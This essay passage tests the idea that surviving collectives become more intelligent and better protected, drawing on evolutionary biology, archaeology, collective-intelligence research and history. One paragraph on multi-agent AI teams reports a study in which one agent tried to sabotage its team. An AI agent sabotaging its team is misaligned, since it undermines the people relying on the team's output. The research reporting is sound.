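Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) then restarted that population from samples frozen at different times. The ability evolved again in a few of the new populations, all of them started from samples frozen at about generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations, which had spread for other reasons or by luck, had apparently made the change possible. The outcome depended on a particular history, which is what Gould meant by contingency.

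Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) later grew *E. coli* in conditions that rewarded eating citrate much more strongly than Lenski's did. Dozens of cultures evolved the ability, some within about 12 generations, so an innovation that is rare in one environment can be nearly routine in another. Smart's claim depends partly on whether inclusive morality is more like faster growth, which evolved in every one of Lenski's populations, or like eating citrate, which was rare in them. If it is like eating citrate, it may depend on rewards that most societies never offer.

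### Driven and passive trends

Even a clear long-term increase may have nothing driving it upwards. Alex made a related point when he told Smart that randomness should always be the default explanation. Smart proposed testing a "developmental hypothesis" alongside it. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea had already worked out a similar test in *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994).

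Suppose that 16 lineages all start at complexity 1, the simplest possible. In each period, half the lineages at every level rise by one and half fall by one, except that lineages at 1 stay there instead of falling. After three periods there are six lineages at 1, six at 2, two at 3 and two at 4. The average has doubled and the maximum has risen to 4, even though lineages above 1 were as likely to fall as to rise. McShea calls this a passive trend. In a driven trend, increases are more common than decreases across the whole population. He proposed three tests to distinguish the two kinds of trend.

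| What to examine | If the trend is driven | If the trend is passive |
|---|---|---|
| The simplest members | They tend to disappear as the minimum rises | They remain |
| Ancestors and descendants well above the floor | Increases outnumber decreases | Increases and decreases are about equally common |
| A branch that started well above the floor | It has the same lopsided spread towards complexity as the whole tree | It spreads about evenly in both directions |

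The history of life as a whole looks passive on the first test, because bacteria are still everywhere after more than three billion years. In 1993 McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors, measuring complexity by how much the vertebrae differ from one another, and found no general bias towards greater complexity.

Other researchers have found driven trends in particular groups. Bruce Saunders and colleagues (1999) studied ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, whose shells had internal walls with increasingly folded edges. Descendants had more complex folds than their ancestors about twice as often as they had simpler ones. Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills (2008) compared ancient crustaceans with living relatives. In 10 or 11 of 12 pairs, depending on the measure, the living animals had more specialized limbs. But biologists have found these trends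 in particular features, and complexity in one part of the body need not go with complexity in another.

If Smart's claim is only about the leading edge, it is weaker evidence for development, because a passive trend would produce the same improvement. Smart points to the apparent acceleration of complexity on Earth, which he thinks continued smoothly even through mass extinctions. But Evo Devo Universe concedes that such timelines depend greatly on the choice of milestones, which can be arbitrary. It also reports that the major transitions slowed down from the start of the universe until life appeared.

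For human societies, McShea's first test gives a more encouraging result, at least on size. The minimum size has risen over the last few centuries because states have absorbed nearly all the small independent bands and villages, though often by conquest. To test morality, historians would have to compare societies with their successors and count how often treatment of the weak improved. They would need to include societies that were already much better than the worst.

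### From embryos to universes

An embryo develops reliably because its instructions were selected over many generations. Earlier embryos had slightly different instructions, and those that lived passed theirs on. Smart accepts something close to this condition when he writes in the 2019 chapter that we can predict development if we have a good enough model or have "seen a prior life cycle" of the same kind of system. A farmer who has never studied genetics can predict what an acorn will become because she has seen other oaks.

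Forests are a more promising comparison for Smart, because a forest has no genome of its own. Evo Devo Universe mentions ecological succession, in which one set of plants replaces another in a fairly regular order, as when weeds, then shrubs, then trees take over an abandoned field. Some stages in human history may also follow a regular order, since nobody can build a railway before learning to work iron. But ecologists know the usual order in a field because they have watched many fields.

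We have seen many individual societies, but only one example of the wider network that Smart's claim is about. In his chapter for NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, he calls Earth a "singular example". Human civilization has no known parent civilization, so no one can say which stages are normal for its kind.

Smart answers that our universe may have descended from earlier universes. He draws on cosmological natural selection, a theory that the physicist Lee Smolin proposed in 1992. Smolin suggested that each black hole creates a new universe, whose physical constants, such as the masses of particles, differ slightly from those of its parent. Universes that make more black holes have more offspring. After many generations, almost any small change to the constants of most universes should reduce the number of black holes they make.

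Unlike most theories about other universes, this one makes a prediction astronomers can check. When a massive star dies, its core may survive as a neutron star, but a core above a certain mass collapses into a black hole. If the constants of our universe favour black holes, that limit should be low. Smolin first put it at about 1.6 times the mass of the sun and later allowed about 2. In 2022 Roger Romani and colleagues reported a neutron star of about 2.35 solar masses, with an uncertainty of 0.17. If the measurement is right, the prediction has probably failed, but the error could instead be in the particular theory of matter inside neutron stars that the prediction also relied on.

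Other parts of the theory are much harder to check. Nobody can look inside a black hole to see whether it contains a universe, let alone one that resembles its parent. Without that resemblance there is no heredity and therefore, by Lewontin's conditions, no natural selection. In *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Function of Life*, Michael Price (2019) supports a version of the theory but admits that we do not know how faithfully black holes would copy the laws of physics. Some physicists have suggested that the constants of new universes might vary completely at random.

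Smart also needs more than Smolin's theory, which favours universes that make black holes and in which life is a by-product. Smart and Price therefore add that intelligent beings may eventually create universes themselves. Price thinks they would do it more accurately than black holes do, and that intelligence is an adaptation for creating universes. But he doesn't claim that intelligent beings made our own universe, partly because someone would then have to explain where those beings came from.

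I don't think Price can easily have it both ways.

 

Selection among universes could have shaped civilization, the way selection shaped embryos, only if earlier civilizations affected how many universes came after them. The first universes may have reproduced only through black holes, with intelligence taking over later, but in that case intelligent beings may well have made our universe after all. If intelligence has never helped a universe reproduce, selection cannot have acted on it, and civilization has no tested programme to follow.

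It is also unclear why such a programme would make civilizations good. Price expects it to favour knowledge, stability and cooperation, because creating a universe would be an enormous scientific project. But a disciplined tyranny might manage the project just as well, and selection among universes would then favour successful tyrannies over kinder civilizations that failed.

Smart thinks advanced civilizations withdraw into something like black holes, and he predicts that within a few decades space telescopes will detect signs of Earth-like planets "winking out". Astronomers could look for this, but they might see the same signs if a planet's inhabitants had destroyed themselves.

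## Whether surviving collectives become more intelligent

Neither selection nor development guarantees that collectives improve, so we have to look at whether they have. Intelligence is the easiest of Smart's three traits to check, because archaeologists can dig up old tools and psychologists can give living groups problems to solve. A collective might become more capable without any collective failing, by connecting more minds, organizing them better, or storing what it learns in the relationships between its members.

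### More minds

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tried to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any people Europeans recorded. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Mainlanders 200 kilometres away had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians seem to have lost some tools after the sea rose. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record soon afterwards.

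Henrich's explanation is that the islanders had too few people to learn from. In his model, everyone has a skill score, and in each generation *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of that person's score by *α*, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Learners' scores also vary, by an amount *β*, and a few learners, through luck or experiment, surpass the person they copied.

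Henrich assumes that the copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. On that assumption the best of *N* people is ahead of the average by *β* ln *N*, and the average copy is 0.577*β* better than the typical one. The change in average skill over one generation is therefore

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Average skill rises only if *N* is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

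Suppose *β* is 1 point, and *α* is 8 points for making fishing nets but only 5 for making clubs.

| | Nets, 4,000 learners | Nets, 1,000 learners | Clubs, 4,000 learners | Clubs, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the best person over the average | 8.3 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Shortfall of the average copy from the best person | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Change in average skill per generation | +0.9 | −0.5 | +3.9 | +2.5 |

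If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, clubs keep improving but nets get worse. It takes about 1,700 learners to maintain net-making and only about 80 to maintain club-making. This fits Henrich's reading of the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools improved a little while more complicated tools disappeared. The model implies diminishing returns, since each doubling of the population adds about 0.7*β* to the gain per generation.

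If Henrich is right, Tasmania is a counterexample to the ageing reading of Smart's claim. Its people survived ten thousand years of isolation but became less capable as a group, without individuals necessarily becoming less clever. Smart could fairly reply, as he did about Rome, that his claim is about the wider network, from which Tasmania had been cut off.

Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference if children learn only from their parents. They also say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, which is easier than making the baskets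 and bark canoes that Tasmanians continued to produce. The claim that Tasmanians forgot how to fish is also in doubt, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered.

In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out that the 2004 paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only some of the time, skills change more slowly but the critical population size stays the same. They also cite studies of foragers and farmers who learn from their parents first and then copy anyone who does better. This answers the objection about parents well. But they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, and the model looks easier to defend than its application to Tasmania, the case it was built to explain.

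Islands elsewhere offer a better test. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations tended to have more kinds, but there were exceptions. Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about 8,000. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Dwight Read denies that these data support Henrich's model.

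Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other cause, and only two of them found that it mattered. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013), found that among 40 farming and herding peoples, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts. Four of the remaining six studies found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger that food would run out.

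Henrich and his co-authors object that the negative studies used census figures, whereas the theory is about how many people share information. A band of 200 that trades with its neighbours may learn from thousands. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute until somebody measures such contact. A model in *Greater than the sum of its parts* suggests that contact could matter a great deal. In its simpler versions, the number of tools a population can maintain grows with the square of its size, so two peoples of equal size who merged would eventually have four times as many tools as either had before.

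Laboratory results conflict too. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the harder design. But in a paper-plane experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019), *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, designs improved over the generations only if each newcomer saw the planes of just one earlier person. Newcomers who saw the work of two or four people made no progress, perhaps because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind.

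### Better organization

Specialization is one way around this problem. When everyone in a village makes their own tools, nobody gets much practice at any one craft. If one family does all the ironwork, each smith gets far more practice, although apprentices have fewer smiths to copy, which should lower skill in Henrich's model. Vaesen and colleagues note that larger societies usually have more specialists, and that neither of the two positive studies accounted for this. Large populations may have better tools because they divide labour, not because they produce more prodigies.

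Psychologists have studied organization on a smaller scale. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) put 699 people into groups of two to five and had them solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgements and negotiate. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in their scores. Individuals show a similar pattern, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence.

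More surprisingly, the group factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. The correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if nobody dominated the conversation.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl et al., 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found the factor again. How members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The body of data is much larger, but it isn't an independent check, because Woolley was a co-author and much of the data came from the same circle of researchers.

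Others doubt that the factor exists, or that it means much. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed several of the earlier datasets and found that the factor explained little of the performance on many tasks. They suggested that a few groups who weren't trying could produce much of the pattern, since they would score badly on everything. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three new studies in which individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns to speak made no difference. Their studies had 312 participants, far fewer than Riedl's team had, so they don't settle the matter, but it is less certain than the 2010 paper suggested that group intelligence is independent of individual intelligence.

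The bigger limitation for Smart's purposes is that most of these groups were strangers who spent a few hours together. The results show that organization can matter, but not whether well-organized groups last longer or whether groups become better organized with age.

### Learning in the connections

The computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Michael Levin argue in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development* (2023) that a collective's intelligence lies in the relationships between its members rather than in the members themselves. Their model is the brain, where each neuron holds little knowledge and learning happens when experience strengthens some connections and weakens others. They think networks of genes, cells or people can also learn like this, and so might improve with age, if their connections are arranged in the right way.

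Watson and Levin's best evidence comes from bodies. In a newt's kidney, about eight cells normally form the ring around a tubule. When experimenters made the cells much larger, fewer of them formed a tubule of the same width, and at the largest size a single cell formed it by bending around itself. The cells reached the same result by different means, which is one definition of intelligence. Watson and Levin call their framework speculative, and kidney cells are very different from human institutions such as parliaments.

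There is some evidence for human groups as well. Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote (1995) taught people to assemble radios, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, groups that had trained together made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately, apparently because they had learned who was good at what. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals. Surgeons who had recently done more operations at a hospital lost fewer patients there, but the practice did not improve their results elsewhere. Some of their skill seems to have depended on their working relationships with a particular team.

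Know-how like this can accumulate as a collective ages, which the ageing reading requires, but it disappears when the members scatter. Like the unwritten habits of firms, it is hard for rivals to copy, so selection between collectives does not easily spread it.

A collective might be able to learn this way without rivals. Watson, Levin and colleagues (2022) hypothesize in *Design for an Individual* that selection acting only on the parts can organize the connections between them. A waiter who gets better tips when one cook prepares the fish will start taking fish orders to her, and the restaurant's service improves without anyone comparing it with another restaurant. This could help Smart's argument, since his global network has no competitors. But members learn whatever benefits them, so the same waiter might learn which colleagues will help him overcharge customers.

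### Ten thousand years of larger societies

Experiments on small groups can't show what happened to whole societies. The best attempt to measure that is Seshat, a databank of past societies better known for a dispute about moralizing gods. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, used its records of 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They coded 51 features at intervals of a century, such as whether a society had professional officials, roads or written laws, and combined them into nine measures:

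- the population of the society, its territory and the population of its largest settlement
- the number of levels in its hierarchy and the specialization of its government
- its infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, kinds of text, and money

The nine measures were so closely related that a single dimension explained about three quarters of the variation. Across the world, societies with large populations nearly always had officials and writing too. Scores tended to rise over the millennia, though with many reversals. This is the section's strongest evidence for the average reading, provided that complexity is a fair measure of intelligence.

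It is only partly fair to treat Seshat's scores as a measure of collective intelligence. Writing and record-keeping help a society learn, but territory and hierarchy are measures of size and control. Seshat also scores whichever society held a region at the time. If an empire conquers fifty villages, the region's score rises sharply, although the villagers may know no more than before and have less say in how their knowledge is used.

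In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin and colleagues tested rival explanations for the rise in social complexity. They asked which conditions in one century predicted greater complexity in the next, after allowing for how complex a society already was. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes. Productive agriculture and new military technology together predicted complexity best, above all the spread of iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Theories that stressed the need for shared services such as irrigation did worse. Trade may explain part of the pattern, as in the earlier study that used distance from the steppe, but few historical theories have been tested so broadly.

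The result fits Turchin's earlier argument, in *Ultrasociety* (2016), that war selected for larger societies. He thinks societies that could hold more people together conquered their neighbours, much as the Nuer did, and that military inventions intensified this competition. In a 2013 simulation of Africa and Eurasia, he and his colleagues reproduced about 65% of the variation in where large states arose between 1500 BC and AD 1500. When they left out the spread of military technology from the steppe, the figure fell to 16%.

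War rewards some kinds of collective intelligence, such as solving the difficult problems of counting a population, storing grain and moving it to the front, but only so far as they help to win. Song China had printed books, paper money, gunpowder weapons and many times the Mongols' population, but the Mongols finished conquering it in 1279. Much of its knowledge survived because the Mongols then relied on Chinese officials and engineers, but the society that had produced that knowledge lost its independence to one that was better at cavalry warfare.

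### The price of intelligence

If intelligence is so useful, it is odd that so few species have much of it. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made this point to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wanted to search for radio signals from other civilizations. In Mayr and Sagan (1996), *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, Mayr estimates that only one of perhaps 50 billion species on Earth has become intelligent enough to found a civilization, whereas eyes evolved independently dozens of times. He could think of only two explanations. Either natural selection doesn't favour high intelligence at all, or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy.

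Experiments with guppies support a milder version of this. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred some lines for larger brains and others for smaller ones. After two generations, large-brained females were better at a number-learning task, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. In a later experiment, large-brained females survived better around a predator, but large-brained males did not. Whether a bigger brain is worth having depends on the dangers an animal faces and what it has to give up.

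Sagan replied that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. He also thought Mayr was using the example of Earth selectively. If one planet is too few to draw conclusions from, Mayr's one in 50 billion proves nothing. If it is enough, Earth shows that an inhabited planet produces a technological species with billions of years to spare. This is a strong reply on the question of aliens, but it gives less support to the idea that survival requires intelligence, because bacteria, fungi and plants have survived without brains.

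Sagan's most relevant argument for Smart's claim concerns asteroids. He put the chance of an impact that would destroy civilization at about 1 in 2,000 per century, so any civilization that lasts long enough must learn to track and deflect asteroids, which takes radio technology. Mayr asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could have been selected for electronic know-how. Mayr had a point, because Sagan describes only survival sorting, which wouldn't help anyone invent the technology. The sorting would also be very slow. At Sagan's rate, a civilization with no defences has about a 95% chance of surviving 10,000 years, longer than any has lasted so far.

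A broader definition of intelligence avoids Mayr's conclusion. In *The Astrobiological Cat*, the biologist Predrag Slijepcevic argues that bacteria are intelligent because they sense their surroundings, exchange genes and solve problems together. If these abilities count as intelligence, it has been everywhere since life began, and there is no general rise for survival to explain.

James Miles makes a different sceptical argument in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. He argues that natural selection stopped making people cleverer once language and culture began to hold large groups together. He offers little evidence that it stopped completely, but he is right that groups can become far more capable while their members stay much the same, as has happened since the invention of writing.

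### Groups of people and AI systems

Adding AI to a group changes its members as well as the connections between them. The harder test is whether the group then outperforms its best member working alone, because otherwise it would do better to let that member decide.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were largest when they made decisions, such as whether a review was fake, and they tended to gain when they created something. Working together also helped when the person started out better than the AI, but hurt when the AI was better. Most of these experiments predate today's systems, but the pattern has a simple explanation that still applies.

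Voting helps a group when its members are about equally good and make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers vote on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If one is right 95% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right only 89% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the expert.

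Doctors and language models seem to meet these conditions. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined some 40,000 diagnoses by doctors with the answers of five models on more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of doctors, groups of models and any individual doctor or model, because doctors often made the correct diagnosis when the models missed it. The researchers combined the answers by formula, so no doctor could defer to a model's confident answer, as one might in a hospital.

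People who talk to the AI as they work can also perform better. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth. The study didn't test the AI on its own, so it can't show whether the people improved on what the AI would have done without them.

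Adding members to a group of only AI agents (models that can act as well as answer) doesn't reliably improve its performance. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which agents could split into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Messages between agents used up effort that a single agent could spend on the problem, and agents working without a coordinator didn't catch one another's errors.

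Aneesh Pappu and colleagues (*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, 2026) let teams of models organize themselves. The teams did worse than their best member, by as much as 37.6%, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams compromised more. Newer models may be better at deferring to an expert, but it isn't obvious that they should always do so, because compromising also made the teams harder to mislead when one agent tried to sabotage them.

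## Whether surviving collectives become better protected

In the experiments on teams of AI models, compromise made the teams less accurate but harder for a saboteur to mislead. A collective can therefore become better protected while becoming less intelligent, so immunity should be tested separately from intelligence.

Researchers can examine a collective's defences directly, or they can measure its hazard rate, the chance that a collective that has survived so far will fail in the next period. Using the hazard rate avoids treating survival as proof of immunity, since a survivor can still fail later. But the rate depends on threats as well as defences, so a village without walls may have a low hazard rate only because nobody wants to attack it.

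### How collectives defend themselves

Bodies, insect colonies and human communities have similar kinds of protection.

| Defence | Body | Honeybee colony | Human community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting intruders | White blood cells react to foreign molecules | Guards check the smell of arriving bees | Customs officers inspect cargo |
| Suppressing cheats | Damaged cells destroy themselves | Workers eat eggs that other workers lay | Auditors check the accounts |
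| Keeping spares | Two kidneys | Workers can raise a new queen from a young larva | Grain stores |
| Remembering attacks | Some immune cells persist after an infection | Queens pass fragments of bacteria to their eggs, which primes the young | Songs and records of past disasters |

The vertebrate immune system can deal with germs that no ancestor met. Its lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, carry receptors that the body assembles largely at random, so for almost any germ, a few lymphocytes will fit. Some also fit the body's own molecules, and the immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the body removes most of these dangerous cells early in life. When a germ arrives, the lymphocytes that fit it multiply, and some remain, so the body reacts faster the next time that germ appears.

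This memory can last a lifetime. Measles reached the remote Faroe Islands in 1781 and not again until 1846, when about 6,000 of the 7,800 inhabitants caught it. The Danish doctor Peter Panum found that none of the old people who had survived measles 65 years earlier caught it again. They had become better protected with age, as the ageing reading requires, but only against measles.

Burnet's distinction between self and nonself dominated immunology for half a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Immunology* (2016), many immunologists now think it is too simple. The body has to tolerate food and helpful gut bacteria, and its response to a molecule depends partly on the circumstances. Societies have a similar problem, because a country that kept out every foreigner would keep out doctors and traders as well as spies.

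Cancer is a form of cheating in which some of a body's cells multiply in a way that harms the rest. In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people are not vastly more prone to cancer than mice, even though a person has more than a thousand times as many cells and lives about thirty times as long. Biologists call this Peto's paradox because every cell division risks a harmful mutation, so large, long-lived animals should get far more cancer than small ones.

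The likely explanation is that animals that evolved large bodies also evolved better defences against cancer. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or destroy themselves, while humans have one. Lisa Abegglen and colleagues (2015) estimated that about 5% of captive elephants die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people. George Butler and colleagues (2025) compared 263 species and found that larger ones get somewhat more cancer, so the paradox is weaker than many biologists thought. But the increase is far smaller than we would expect from the difference in cell numbers.

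Selection has probably improved the largest cell collectives' defences against cancer, which fits the leading-edge reading. But size doesn't automatically bring protection, since taller people get cancer more often than shorter ones. The ageing reading fits the evidence less well, because cancer becomes much more common as people get older. Selection does little to prevent this, since a defence that only helps animals too old to breed hardly affects how many offspring they leave.

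Insect colonies, whose members are not genetically identical, have to control cheats. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. If the queen has mated with *n* males who father equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness is 1/8 + 1/(4*n*) to another worker's son and 1/4 to the queen's son. If the queen has mated with only one male, a worker is more closely related to the other workers' sons (3/8). If the queen has mated with more than two, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons, so she can pass on more copies of her genes by destroying the other workers' eggs. Honeybee queens typically mate with ten or more males, and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

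Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks (2006) compared ten species of bees and wasps and found that where policing was more effective, fewer workers tried to lay eggs. But policing sometimes fails. In 1990 South African beekeepers moved Cape honeybees north into the range of another race. Cape workers can produce daughters without mating. The descendants of a single worker spread from colony to colony, where they did little work and laid eggs that the other bees failed to remove. They have killed many thousands of colonies.

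### Moral norms as an immune system

The biologist David Sloan Wilson thinks human groups have immune systems too. In an essay for ProSocial World, he argues that a group becomes an organism once it has suppressed competition among its members enough to work as a unit, as single cells did when they formed animals. Every organism needs protection from invaders and from its own rogue parts. He thinks morality protects human groups by marking who belongs, punishing cheats as the body attacks cancer, and removing foreign beliefs as the body removes germs.

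The comparison to an immune system fits some groups well. Wilson describes how Wikipedia's volunteers constantly remove self-serving material added by companies and activists, and notes that the volunteers themselves compare the site to an organism with an immune system. But he admits that most groups don't exist to collect facts. They attack inconvenient truths and defend false beliefs that help them survive, so QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, has an immune system just as its opponents do. He also accepts that past moral systems nearly always excluded some people as "them".

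Such a system can work badly for everyone outside the group, as the treatment of whistleblowers shows. Wilson says a group may treat a member who exposes its wrongdoing as a cancer when the group is itself a cancer in the larger society. Honest warnings can provoke the same reaction. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about patients with a disease that resembled SARS. This attempt to stop rumours hindered the response to an epidemic.

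I think the deeper problem with Wilson's comparison is that if a group counts as an organism only after it has suppressed cheating, organisms have defences partly by definition. We still have to find out which human groups qualify. The cells of a body also have almost identical genes and can't leave, whereas people belong to several groups at once and disagree about what each is for. A rule against criticizing the boss may look like an immune response but protect only the boss. To show that it protects the firm, we would have to compare firms with and without it.

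### Why protection need not accumulate

Good defences can become less effective because attackers adapt. In 1950 the Australian government released myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains soon became common, because rabbits that lived longer spread the virus for longer. The rabbits also evolved resistance. In one area, the death rate from a standard strain fell from 90% to 26% after seven epidemics. The virus then evolved again, and by the 1990s some strains could severely suppress a rabbit's immune system. Human attackers can adapt by inventing new weapons. The land walls of Constantinople kept out armies for about a thousand years, until the Ottomans brought heavy cannon in 1453.

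Leigh Van Valen thought this was the normal condition of life. In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), he plotted how many of the genera or families in each of dozens of groups of organisms had lasted for a given time. On a logarithmic scale, most of the plots were nearly straight lines, which means that a roughly constant proportion of the remaining genera died out in each period, so old genera were no safer than young ones. For example, if half of a group's genera died out within 10 million years, about half of the rest died out in the next 10 million.

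He called his explanation the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Any improvement in one species makes life harder for its competitors, predators or prey, so none of them stays ahead for long. But random physical shocks could also produce a constant risk of extinction. The risk is also not exactly constant. Seth Finnegan, Jonathan Payne and Steve Wang (2008) found that younger genera of marine animals had generally been more likely to go extinct than older ones.

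Defences can also attack what they are supposed to protect. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. A state looking for traitors runs a similar risk because traitors are rare. Suppose there are 100 traitors among a million citizens, and the secret police suspect 90% of the traitors and 1% of the loyal citizens. If they arrest everyone they suspect, they will arrest 90 traitors and about 10,000 loyal citizens. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's police arrested thousands of army officers for alleged disloyalty, and three of the Red Army's five marshals were dead by early 1939. The army then performed badly against much smaller Finnish forces in the winter of 1939–40.

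Preparing for familiar dangers can leave a system exposed to unfamiliar ones. Jean Carlson and John Doyle (1999) showed this with a model forest on a grid. Sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and each fire burns every tree connected to the one it starts on. A designer can leave squares empty as firebreaks but wants to keep as many trees as possible. The best design puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common. Ordinary fires then do little damage, but a fire can destroy a large part of the forest if it starts in an unusual place or if a firebreak has a small gap.

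Having many spares is of little use if the same event can disable all of them. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside electricity, and the spare generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, whose owners had planned for waves of about 6 metres. Nearly all the generators failed, many of them because they were in basements.

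These weaknesses are a problem for Smart's belief that networks become more stable as they become more complex. The ecologist Robert May showed in 1972 that a large random network of interacting species is almost certain to be stable only if

*σ*√(*SC*) < 1

where *S* is the number of species, *C* is the fraction of pairs that interact, and *σ* is the typical strength of an interaction, compared with each species' tendency to return to its normal numbers. If *C* is 10% and *σ* is 0.2, the limit is 250 species. In a larger network, small disturbances tend to grow. Real ecosystems aren't random and can be stable above May's limit, but then their stability depends on how they are arranged. The commenter Alex told Smart much the same thing. He agreed that complexity usually makes ecological webs more robust, but pointed out that some networks have single points of failure. If honeybees disappeared,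 for instance, many plants and foods would go too.

### Measured risks of failure

Van Valen's comparison of genera of different ages doesn't show whether extinction became rarer over geological time, but in the sea it probably did. David Raup and Jack Sepkoski (1982) recorded when about 3,300 families of marine animals appeared and disappeared, and found that losses outside mass extinctions fell from about 4.6 families per million years in the early Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago, to about 2 in recent times. They noted that one would expect this decline if evolution gradually improved fitness. The decline is also some of the best evidence for the average reading of the claim about immunity.

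Later researchers found explanations for the decline in extinction rates that did not require lineages to have become better at surviving. Karl Flessa and David Jablonski (1985) suggested that families had come to contain more species, so it took more extinctions to eliminate a family even if each species was no safer than before. If every species has a 50% chance of dying out in some period, independently of the others, a family of two has a 25% chance of disappearing and a family of five only about 3%. Norman Gilinsky (1994) attributed much of the decline to the loss of groups with a high turnover, such as the trilobites, which is survival sorting on a large scale. John Alroy (2008) used better records of individual fossil finds and confirmed that extinction rates had fallen, but he warned that the trend might result from the way biologists classify animals.

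*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) provides the most relevant evidence for human societies. It applied survival analysis, the method doctors use to study how the risk of death changes with age, to 324 premodern states. These states spanned about five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience, a website about environmental and social problems, reports that the team found a similar rise among 291 societies in the Seshat historical database.

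The result contradicts the ageing reading, and it is more striking because survival sorting alone would have lowered the average risk, as it did with the frail and sturdy collectives. For the average to rise, individual states must have weakened, or their circumstances worsened, fast enough to outweigh the sorting. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, or institutions that enriched the elite might have caused this, but their analysis doesn't test these causes.

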